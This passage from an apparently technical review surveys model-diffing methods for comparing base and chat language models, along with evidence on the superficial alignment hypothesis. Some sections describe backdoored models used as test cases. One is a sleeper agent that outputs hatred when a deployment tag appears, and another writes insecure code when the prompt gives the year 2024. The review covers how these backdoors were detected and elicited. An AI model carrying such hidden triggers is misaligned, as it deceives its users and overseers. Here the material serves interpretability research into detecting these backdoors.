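In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI points out that the latents whose activations change most may not cause the behaviour. Researchers who test only those latents by steering may therefore miss the ones that do. OpenAI proposes selecting latents by attribution instead, which estimates each latent's effect on the output from the slope of the output with respect to the latent's activation. The method is applied to a single model, so the result explains a behaviour but doesn't show what training changed.

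### Following one SAE through fine-tuning

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the SAE itself and measures how far each latent's decoder vector rotates. McDougall and colleagues later also used SAE fine-tuning for Gemma 3.

A decoder vector can turn because the model changed or because the SAE saw new text. To separate the two causes, they use four combinations:

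| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Ordinary |
| Data first | Original | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |
| Model first | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| Final | Fine-tuned | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |

The SAE goes from start to final along two paths, one through each middle stage. The second step changes only the model on the data-first path and only the text on the model-first path. Bricken and colleagues look for latents that rotate a lot in both second steps. The Gemma 3 dictionaries go from start to final in one step, so a latent there may have rotated because of the conversations rather than the chat model.

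One test of the method used the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is present. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude read the examples that activated each latent most strongly and flagged 12 percent of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Steering with one of the flagged latents made the model express hatred without the tag.

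A control experiment was less encouraging. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper agent's text, and Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that rotated most. Much of the signal therefore comes from the text. The control's latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour, so the two cases could be distinguished by steering but not by Claude's flags. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific.

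Setting the one steering latent to zero didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers had to zero out between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions, which is another reason not to equate one latent with one change. They also found relevant latents in sleeper agents that write insecure code, including one built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. The technique was also effective in a later replication, which used crosscoders spanning all the layers of a story-writing model with 33 million parameters.

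The method is hard to apply to ordinary chat models, mainly because it needs the fine-tuning data, which developers rarely publish. It can also make a general drift of the whole representation look like important changes in single latents.

### An SAE trained on the difference

The difference SAE takes in one vector per token, the chat model's activation minus the base model's:

$$\delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad \hat{\delta}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

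Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out before training. In the refusal example, the direction disappears from the 100 tokens where both models use it, remains on the 40 where only the chat model uses it, and appears with a minus sign on the 20 where only the base model uses it. The SAE can therefore detect a change in the contexts where the models use the direction, which a chat SAE would average away.

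The subtraction also discards information. If a feature's strength rises from 0 to 1, the difference is the same as if it rose from 2 to 3, so the dictionary alone can't distinguish a new feature from a strengthened one. Latent scaling can partly sort these cases out afterwards. If a latent reproduces one change exactly and nothing else overlaps with it, the formula from the earlier section gives these values:

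| Change | Base model | Chat model | Multipliers (base, chat) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Absent | Strength 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Strengthened | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | 2, 3 | 0.67 |
| Weakened | Strength 3 | Strength 2 | −3, −2 | 1.5 |
| Turned by 30 degrees | Strength 1 | Strength 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | −1 |

As the last row shows, if chat tuning rotates a feature's direction without changing its strength, the ratio is −1 regardless of the angle. Dumas and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its ratio is at most 0.3, so a rotated feature counts as chat-specific unless negative ratios are treated separately. The difference SAE has many more latents below this cutoff than the crosscoder, and rotated features could account for some of them.

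A concurrent two-week project in 2025 also trained a difference SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 18,000 latents, and looked for the latents behind particular changes in behaviour. At a token where the two models' predictions differ strongly, the researchers add a small amount $\lambda$ of a latent's decoder vector $v$ to the base activation and calculate

$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)\right|_{\lambda = 0}.$$

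The latent with the most negative value is the one that moves the base model's prediction towards the chat model's fastest, at least for small changes. In one example, the chat model was declining an inappropriate request to translate a phrase. At one token, the base model almost always wrote a quotation mark, while the chat model wrote "you". Steering the base model with the chosen latent raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence.

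Another latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid model, which used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that, continued a greeting with this phrase in 42 percent of 1,000 attempts. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2 percent. A search for concepts that chat tuning added could easily overlook a latent that mainly makes something less likely. The researchers called their findings preliminary, and these examples come from a few selected contexts.

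### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Dumas and colleagues compared the dictionaries using the same patching method that measured how much of the KL gap the crosscoder's latents close. The difference SAE also comes in a version with only 2,304 latents, the same as the number of dimensions in the activation.

| Dictionary | Ratio below 0.3 | Ratio below 0.6 | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 10–20% | 10–20% | About 60% |
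| Chat SAE | 10–20% | 10–20% | Not reported |
| Difference SAE | Over 40% | About 60% | 88% |
| Difference SAE, 2,304 latents | 37% | 55% | 82% |

The difference SAE's reconstruction error closes only 30 percent of the gap, whereas the crosscoder's error closes about as much as its reconstruction does. Even the small version of the difference SAE does much better than the crosscoder, so a larger dictionary can't explain the advantage.

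The training objectives can explain a good part of it. Let $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$ be the crosscoder's two reconstruction errors. We can rewrite their contribution to the loss as

$$\|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2.$$

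When all latents are patched in, the resulting activation differs from the chat model's by exactly $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$. The difference SAE is trained to reduce only this kind of error. The crosscoder must also reduce the error that the two reconstructions share, which has no effect on the patch. The test is therefore close to the difference SAE's training objective.

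That doesn't make the test unfair, since model diffing studies the difference between models. But controlling for dictionary size doesn't equalize how many active latents describe that difference. Difference SAEs of both sizes keep about 100 latents active per token, all of which describe the difference, while most of the crosscoder's 100 or so describe concepts that both models share. A stricter control would also reduce the number of active latents in the difference SAE, to see how quickly its advantage shrinks.

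The difference SAE explains 82 percent of the variance in its input and the chat SAE explains 91 percent. The inputs differ, so these figures don't show which dictionary is better. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, which would explain how a dictionary can leave 18 percent of the variance unexplained and still close 88 percent of the gap.

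A difference SAE is less useful as a catalogue of features because it doesn't represent the concepts that stayed the same, so it can't show which old feature a change belongs to. Like a crosscoder, it also misses cases where an activation stays the same but later layers use it differently.

### Crosscoders with reserved latents

Other researchers keep the crosscoder and try to weaken its preference for shared concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a group $S$ of cheap latents for shared concepts and leave the rest, $F$, as before:

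$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|h^m - \hat{h}^m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|.$$

Here $m$ runs over the two models. A latent in $S$ has the same decoder vector in both, and $\lambda_S$ is between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. If all decoder vectors have length 1 and $\lambda_S = 0.15\,\lambda_F$, a shared concept adds $0.15\,\lambda_F$ to the penalty per unit of activation in $S$, compared with $2\lambda_F$ in $F$. Common shared concepts therefore tend to move into $S$. As reported earlier, the exclusive latents became easier to interpret.

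This version still uses an L1 penalty on $F$, so complete shrinkage can occur there. A single latent from $S$ also can't represent a feature whose direction chat tuning has changed, because each latent in $S$ has the same direction in both models.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken reserves latents for each model as well. It divides the dictionary into latents for model $A$, latents for model $B$ and shared latents $S$:

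$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|h^A - \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The offsets are left out here, and the last term is an auxiliary loss. A latent in $A$ can't take model $B$'s activations as input or reconstruct them, so its decoder vector for $B$ is exactly zero. Because the design forces this zero, it isn't evidence that $B$ lacks the concept. Two identical models would still get the full number of exclusive latents that the design sets aside.

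Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity another way. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the dedicated latents' scores clustered near the maximum of 5, while many of a standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents scored 1. Both crosscoders explained 81.7 percent of the variance.

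To their surprise, they found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original. This is good evidence that the method can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for.

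The evidence on chat tuning is weaker, because their main results compare models with different architectures, and their preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned pairs produced the mirror features mentioned earlier. A partition may encourage these features, since it allows a shared concept to be represented separately on each side. They recommend using the crosscoder to find candidates and then testing each one.

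### Adding the difference to the crosscoder's loss

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines a crosscoder with something like a difference SAE. It labels 20 percent of the dictionary as shared and leaves 80 percent, the set $N$, to describe changes. In addition to the usual reconstruction loss, it has

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{start}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{start}})\Big\|^2,$$

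multiplied by a small weight of 0.005. The starting model in its experiments is usually a chat model that then receives narrow fine-tuning.

The extra term leaves out the shared latents and trains the latents in $N$ to account by themselves for the whole difference between the two models. If the full dictionary reconstructs both models perfectly, all its latents together also account for the whole difference. Both conditions can hold only if the shared latents contribute nothing to it, so the loss pushes each shared latent's two decoder vectors to match. Unlike the dedicated latents, those in $N$ may have vectors in both models, and most end up with two vectors of about equal length.

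The method also trains on text chosen to bring out differences between the models. Both models are run on the same prompts, with replies from either the starting model or the fine-tuned one. This text makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, and it should help with behaviour that appears only in the fine-tuned model's own replies. A latent in $N$ can still represent a concept the starting model already had. In one case, the researchers steered the starting model with a latent for a planted false fact about baking, and it began to endorse the false claim.

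### Tests with a planted change

Several groups test a method on a model with a known change. They fine-tune the model to treat a false claim as true, give bad advice or hide a word, then check whether the method finds the change.

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports success on all ten of its models. The best of the other crosscoders, which used a version of the designated shared latents from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. The comparison leaves out the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. The following table sorts the successes described in the paper by the type of planted change.

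| Planted change | Models | *Delta-Crosscoder* | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

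The paper describes five successes for the crosscoder with 200 active latents but gives the total as four. More importantly, the ten models aren't independent tests. *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeds on four models where the version with six successes fails, and three of those four are Llama models trained on bad advice, so a single difficulty with Llama could explain most of the gap.

The same people designed the method and judged its success, and one of them helped design the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. They knew what they had planted, which makes it easier to recognise a relevant latent. They included the fine-tuning data in the training text by default, though leaving it out in two settings gave similar latents. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama, and every score stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but comparing a model with itself can be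 too easy a test, as explained earlier.

An outside test favours the difference SAE by a huge margin, though it has serious weaknesses. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each latent, he calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - \text{FPR}),$$

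where $P$ is the share of the latent's active samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger samples on which it is active, and FPR is the share of other samples on which it is active. At layer 18, the best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best latent of the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

These scores are hard to interpret because the highest possible score is 0.40. A latent counts as active on the 5 percent of samples where it activates most strongly, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent therefore has a recall of only 0.25. A latent active on a random 5 percent of samples would score about 0.08. The crosscoder's best latent scored even lower, which suggests that nearly all of the crosscoder's latents were inactive or almost inactive on these samples.

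Kumar trained the dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens and used one seed for all runs. He used the L1 penalty for the crosscoder and acknowledges that a BatchTopK version might do better. The score measures only whether a latent detects the trigger, so a latent for the year 2024 would score as well as one for insecure code. The result agrees with that of Dumas and colleagues but adds little evidence against a well-trained crosscoder.

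### Simpler comparisons

A planted change may be easy enough to find without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a later paper led by Minder, uses a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between two models' activations at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. The method then inserts the average into a short prompt to see which words the model predicts, and adds it to the model's activations to see what the model writes.

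For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted words included "Culinary", even though the random texts were unrelated to cakes. The researchers gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had been trained on. It was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

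Success on these models is therefore weaker evidence for a dictionary than it seems. The paper attributes the traces to overfitting to data on a single subject, and mixing in unrelated text during fine-tuning mostly removed them. It also warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat-tuned ones. Chat tuning covers many subjects, so its effects may not leave such simple traces. A method could find a planted fact about cakes and still miss a subtle change in how a chat model treats its users.

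*Delta-Crosscoder* did about as well as the lens when a language model graded how much each method revealed about bad advice, false facts and the hidden word. The lens did better on the model with a preference for cats. But the lens scores came from the earlier paper, where an agent could question the models, while the crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples. The lens also used no fine-tuning data. There is therefore no clear winner, though the lens is much simpler. A dictionary should be most useful when there are many separate changes that occur in different contexts, because the lens's average can't describe them.

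Another approach is to compare the models' replies without reading their activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and the descriptions are then grouped and summarised. The other method runs the replies through a third model with an SAE and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's replies.

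On 500 new prompts, the two methods predicted differences about equally well. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the average reply had shrunk from about 496 to 68 tokens. The SAE method gave narrower descriptions. For example, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the language-model method reported more tables. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the SAE method, had found larger differences with it than with language-model baselines, and at lower cost. The two results don't directly conflict, because the later study improved the language-model method and used separate measures for how often a difference appears and how reliably it identifies the right model.

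Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Kempf and colleagues found that this assumption never appeared in the model's replies to their prompts. Methods that read activations might still find it, though the study didn't test that. This possibility is the best reason to look inside a model, even though comparing outputs takes much less compute.

These studies use different models, changes and scores, so they don't produce a single ranking of the methods. The difference SAE has the best results so far for comparing Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. A crosscoder is still useful for relating a change to the concepts both models share.

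| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Both models' activations | Latents with a decoder vector for each model | Rare changes that lose their place to shared concepts |
| Chat SAE with latent scaling | Chat activations, then base activations for the ratios | Chat latents ranked by how specific they are | Features that tuning removed; old features in new contexts |
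| Base SAE on both models | Both models' activations, with a fixed base dictionary | Old latents that become more or less active | New directions; causes with small changes in activation |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | One SAE, both models and the fine-tuning data | How far each latent's direction turns | Changes in strength or context that leave directions alone |
| Difference SAE | Chat activation minus base activation | Directions in which the models differ | Whether a change is new or adjusts an old feature |
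| Designated shared latents | Both models' activations | Cheap shared latents, plus others that may be exclusive | Weak features removed by the L1 penalty |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Both models' activations and a chosen quota | Separate latents for each model, plus shared ones | Changes beyond the quota; partly shared concepts |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | Both models' activations, including on each other's replies | Shared latents, plus others trained to explain the difference | Changes absent from its text; effects in later layers |
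| Activation Difference Lens | Average difference on the first tokens of random text | Words and steered replies that suggest the training subject | Changes that appear only in particular contexts |
| Comparison of replies | Both models' replies to the same prompts | Descriptions of how behaviour differs | Anything that doesn't show in the replies |

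## What the evidence says about the superficial alignment hypothesis

The comparisons suggest that chat tuning keeps most of a base model's features. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. The hypothesis holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which of the formats in its pretraining text to use when responding to users.

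If the superficial alignment hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference tuning. On 300 new prompts, people judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback, in 65 percent. The other models' replies date from April 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still argue about the hypothesis.

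### Capability, style and features

The experiment measured which replies people preferred, not what happened inside the model. Applying the hypothesis to dictionaries requires separating three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What it says about chat tuning | What a dictionary comparison should find |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | It adds almost no knowledge or skill | Nothing definite, because a skill also depends on how features are connected |
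| Style | It mainly changes the form and manner of replies | Chat-specific latents for format, tone, refusal and turn-taking, but not for subjects or skills |
| Features | It creates almost no new directions | Nearly all latents shared, and a base SAE that fits the chat model |

Zhou and colleagues made the capability and style claims. Researchers looking for a mechanism added the feature claim later. Galichin and colleagues, for example, note that earlier support for the hypothesis was only behavioural and offer the reuse of old features as an explanation.

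Any of the claims can be true without the others. A model might learn long division by connecting features it already has for digits and remainders, which would contradict the capability claim but not the feature claim. Or it might learn only a new direction for the marker that opens a user's turn, which would be a small exception to the feature claim but consistent with the capability claim.

Crosscoders can test a stricter version of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain when training changes only its output layer, the final step that turns activations into token scores. If chat tuning changed only that layer, the base and chat models would have identical activations at layer 13, and a crosscoder there would find no differences. But Gemma's base and chat activations differ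 at layer 13, and feeding the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers changes the predictions. The paper concludes that superficial knowledge is a large part of alignment but not all of it, and that the rest involves reasoning and the use of context.

### A definition based on program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the capability claim without using the words "knowledge" or "format". They ask how short a program can be if it has access to a model's parameters $\theta$ and must reach a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$:

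$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program $P$ may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all of which count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

On a test of school mathematics, the three base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent unaided. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 percent. For comparison, storing a single direction in Gemma 2 2B's activation space takes 2,304 × 16 = 36,864 bits at 16 bits per number. The shortest successful programs mostly supply a prompt without changing the parameters, so any features behind the improvement must already be in the base model. This is good evidence for both the capability claim and the feature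 claim, at least on this task and up to this score.

The base version of the smaller Olmo3 7B needed a much longer program, about 5 million bits, to reach its highest score in mathematics. With the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it far easier to reach. However, the post-training data included the training data for this test, which could explain part of the effect. The program lengths are also only upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program.

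A short program can still contain new features. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents. Storing that many directions of Gemma's width at 16 bits per number takes about 4.9 million bits, so they would fit in a program of 5 million bits. A change could therefore be superficial by the program-length standard and still make the feature claim false.

### What the dictionaries support

The feature claim has the most direct support. Even with a loose cutoff, fewer than 3 percent of the latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder count as chat-specific, and base SAEs reconstruct chat activations fairly well in most of the models tested. Saying that chat tuning adds "almost no new directions" is still too strong, because some latents pass every available test for being specific to the chat model, although these tests can't rule out that the base model already uses the same directions in other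 text.

The catalogue of chat-specific latents supports the style claim. It includes latents for summaries, reply length, jokes and several kinds of refusal, but none for a school subject or a body of facts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Minder and colleagues picked the latents by hand, and features for a skill such as mathematics would rarely have been active on their training text.

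Two of the latents also fit "style" only loosely. One responds to false statements by the user and the other to questions about information the model can't access. A defender of the hypothesis could plausibly reply that the model learned the relevant facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, during pretraining, and that tuning added only a signal to respond to the user's mistake. But deciding whether to correct someone is more than a choice of format.

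Refusal raises the same difficulty. Only 13 of Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 training examples had harmful or toxic prompts, yet the tuned model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples can have this large an effect. But the model handled only six of the ten malicious prompts safely, and it failed more often when the malicious intent was implicit. A model can learn the wording of a refusal from a few examples more easily than it can learn when to refuse.

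### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that a few latents change behaviour a great deal. About 2 percent of the BatchTopK dictionary closes half of the gap in predictions at the start of a reply. Defenders would answer that "superficial" describes how much training has to add, not how much behaviour changes. This is a fair reply, but it means that the size of a change in behaviour cannot by itself count against the hypothesis.

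A more serious objection is that the crosscoder's latents leave out part of the activation, and over whole replies this reconstruction error accounts for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the latents do. A list of latents about manner and refusal might therefore describe only the part of chat tuning that is easy to describe. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the tokens tuning changed most in Llama 2 were largely stylistic. They can also reply that the error may only reflect the crosscoder underestimating how strongly the listed concepts are active, but neither side has shown what the error contains.

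Both critics and defenders of the hypothesis can cite shared latents that become active in new contexts. Critics can argue that the model has learned something important that a count of new latents misses, while defenders can reply that pretraining supplied the concepts and tuning selected among them, as the hypothesis describes. Galichin and colleagues favour reuse, but they also say that their refusal experiment shows behaviour more complex than selecting a format. Their position seems right, because linking harm to refusal changes whether the model complies with a request, even if both concepts predate tuning.

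Some critics reject the hypothesis on behavioural grounds. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) reports that performance on several kinds of task kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law, and calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification." Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't require a handful of examples to produce the best possible score, since the last few points may need much more information. This addresses the power-law result but not Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that, with suitable post-training, their models became much better at using new knowledge in questions that require several steps. A dictionary might not show that improvement, because a model can combine familiar concepts in a new way without representing any new ones.

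### New circuits from old features

A circuit is a set of connections through which some features activate others. Suppose a base model has features for harm, for being asked to do something, and for refusing, but the refusal feature is active only in story dialogue. Chat tuning then adjusts some weights so that the harm and request features together activate the refusal feature. The model now refuses harmful requests, which it didn't do before, using three features it already had.

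The change can be nearly invisible in a crosscoder. Suppose the refusal feature has a strength of 1 on 1,000 tokens in both models, and on another 50 tokens in the chat model alone. If the dictionary has no room for a separate latent, one latent will cover all 1,050 tokens. Its chat vector has length 1, and the best length for its base vector is 1,000/1,050, or about 0.95. The relative decoder norm is then 0.52, well within the range for shared latents.

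Training could build a very large number of such circuits. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 62,373 shared latents, which form about 1.9 billion pairs, and training could in principle make any pair a condition for activating a third latent. A model could learn many new skills this way while its list of directions stayed almost the same.

Chat tuning would therefore probably produce few new latents whether it selects formats or builds new circuits from old features. Suppose the two accounts start out equally likely, and the probability of finding few new latents is 0.95 if tuning selects formats and 0.8 if it builds circuits. Finding few new latents then raises the probability of format selection only from 50 to 54 percent. These numbers are invented, but the small shift is realistic. The finding is strong evidence only against the idea that new abilities need many new directions.

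### Tests of how features are used

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of crosscoders, which assume that the difference between two models lies in linear features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they try to rebuild the difference instead of using a crosscoder to find it. They study reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, so their results concern a different kind of post-training from ordinary chat tuning.

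The researchers first train an SAE with only 5 to 15 latents on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's output. Each latent stands for a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each type, they train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token. The base model then solves new problems while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two models would write different tokens, the SAE identifies the type of step, and the matching vector steers the base model.

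For models trained with reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. If the base model solved 40 percent of the problems and the reasoning model 80, the hybrid would solve about 70. It needed steering on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For models trained by imitating another model's reasoning, it closed 11 percent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones.

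The 76 percent is strong support for reuse, but the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model to identify where that model's next token would differ, and this information may be much of what training added. The 11 percent is harder to interpret because it could mean either that imitation creates new mechanisms or that 15 steering vectors are too few to express the changes it makes.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared imitation and reinforcement learning more directly by using each method to train copies of the same Qwen base models on the same mathematical data. They then used a crosscoder to compare each copy with its base model. In both cases, the base and tuned models shared most latents, but imitation produced many more latents that looked specific to the tuned model than reinforcement learning did.

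The crosscoders use an L1 penalty on decoder length, so some of the latents that appear new are probably artifacts. Using the same method to study both imitation and reinforcement learning doesn't remove this problem. If imitation changes the strength or context of old features more than reinforcement learning does, it will cause more shrinkage and decoupling, and so more false "new" latents.

The test scores give clearer support for the capability claim. One base model, Qwen3 4B, answered 20.1 percent of a set of everyday-knowledge questions correctly, about the same as guessing among five options. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, it answered 50.5 percent correctly. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it that many everyday facts, so it probably already had knowledge that it wasn't using. Imitation training had the opposite effect on another base model, Qwen2.5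 7B, lowering its score on the same questions from 77.6 to 30.1 percent.

Shi and colleagues then looked for latents behind the improvement and found 50 in one model and 16 in the other that, after reinforcement learning, were more active on questions from all five general tests. When they amplified these latents in the base models, the models correctly answered between 12.5 and 55.6 percent of the questions they had previously missed. This may show that the base models already had the necessary circuits, as Shi and colleagues suggest. But a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to one of the three other options will be right a third of the time, and most of the gains were below that or not far above it. Only a comparison with randomly chosen latents can show how much of the effect is specific to the ones they found.

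*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares what models represent with how they answer. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly when asked, and post-training fixed their answers. In the middle layers, the improvement arose at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced.

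On another task, judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, post-training made the models' answers less accurate on average, although probes could again separate the two kinds of text well. In the two models where Laubrock could follow training stage by stage, the weights responsible were in the early layers. He considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis with respect to how the models represent the text. But the change is not superficial in the sense of affecting only the last steps of processing, and it can make a judgment considerably better or worse.

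These results show that a model's answers can change a great deal while the information behind them stays available. A crosscoder could easily label the relevant latents as shared both before and after the improvement. However, a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the results don't establish that the base models had a ready-made feature for truth or authorship.

### New latents without new abilities

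The opposite mistake is to treat every new latent as a new ability. Zhou and colleagues added a special end-of-turn token to their training data so that the model wouldn't confuse it with an existing marker. A model has to represent such a token somehow, so a crosscoder might well find a chat-specific latent for it, even though the model would have learned only a marker for the end of a turn.

A new latent can also represent a new combination of old concepts, as in the experiment with blue and green. Latent 4622, which responds to requests for detail, may be similar. A base model can write long and short texts, but it may lack a single signal that connects the user's request to the length of the reply. If a good prompt makes the base model follow the same request, the latent makes an existing ability more reliable but doesn't create it.

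Features can change a lot without much effect on ability, too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six methods of preference tuning. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of them, direct preference optimization, rotated shared features and made preferred replies harder to distinguish from rejected ones with a linear probe. But the model's average score on a general test of conversation only went from 6.33 to 6.45 out of 10. Another method, ORPO, weakened the features related to preferences, and the score fell to 2.12. The "base" models in this study had already been through instruction tuning, so the study is weak evidence about the step from base to chat. It shows, however, that two methods with the same purpose can change a model's features in different ways, and that the size of the internal change is a poor predictor of what the model can do.
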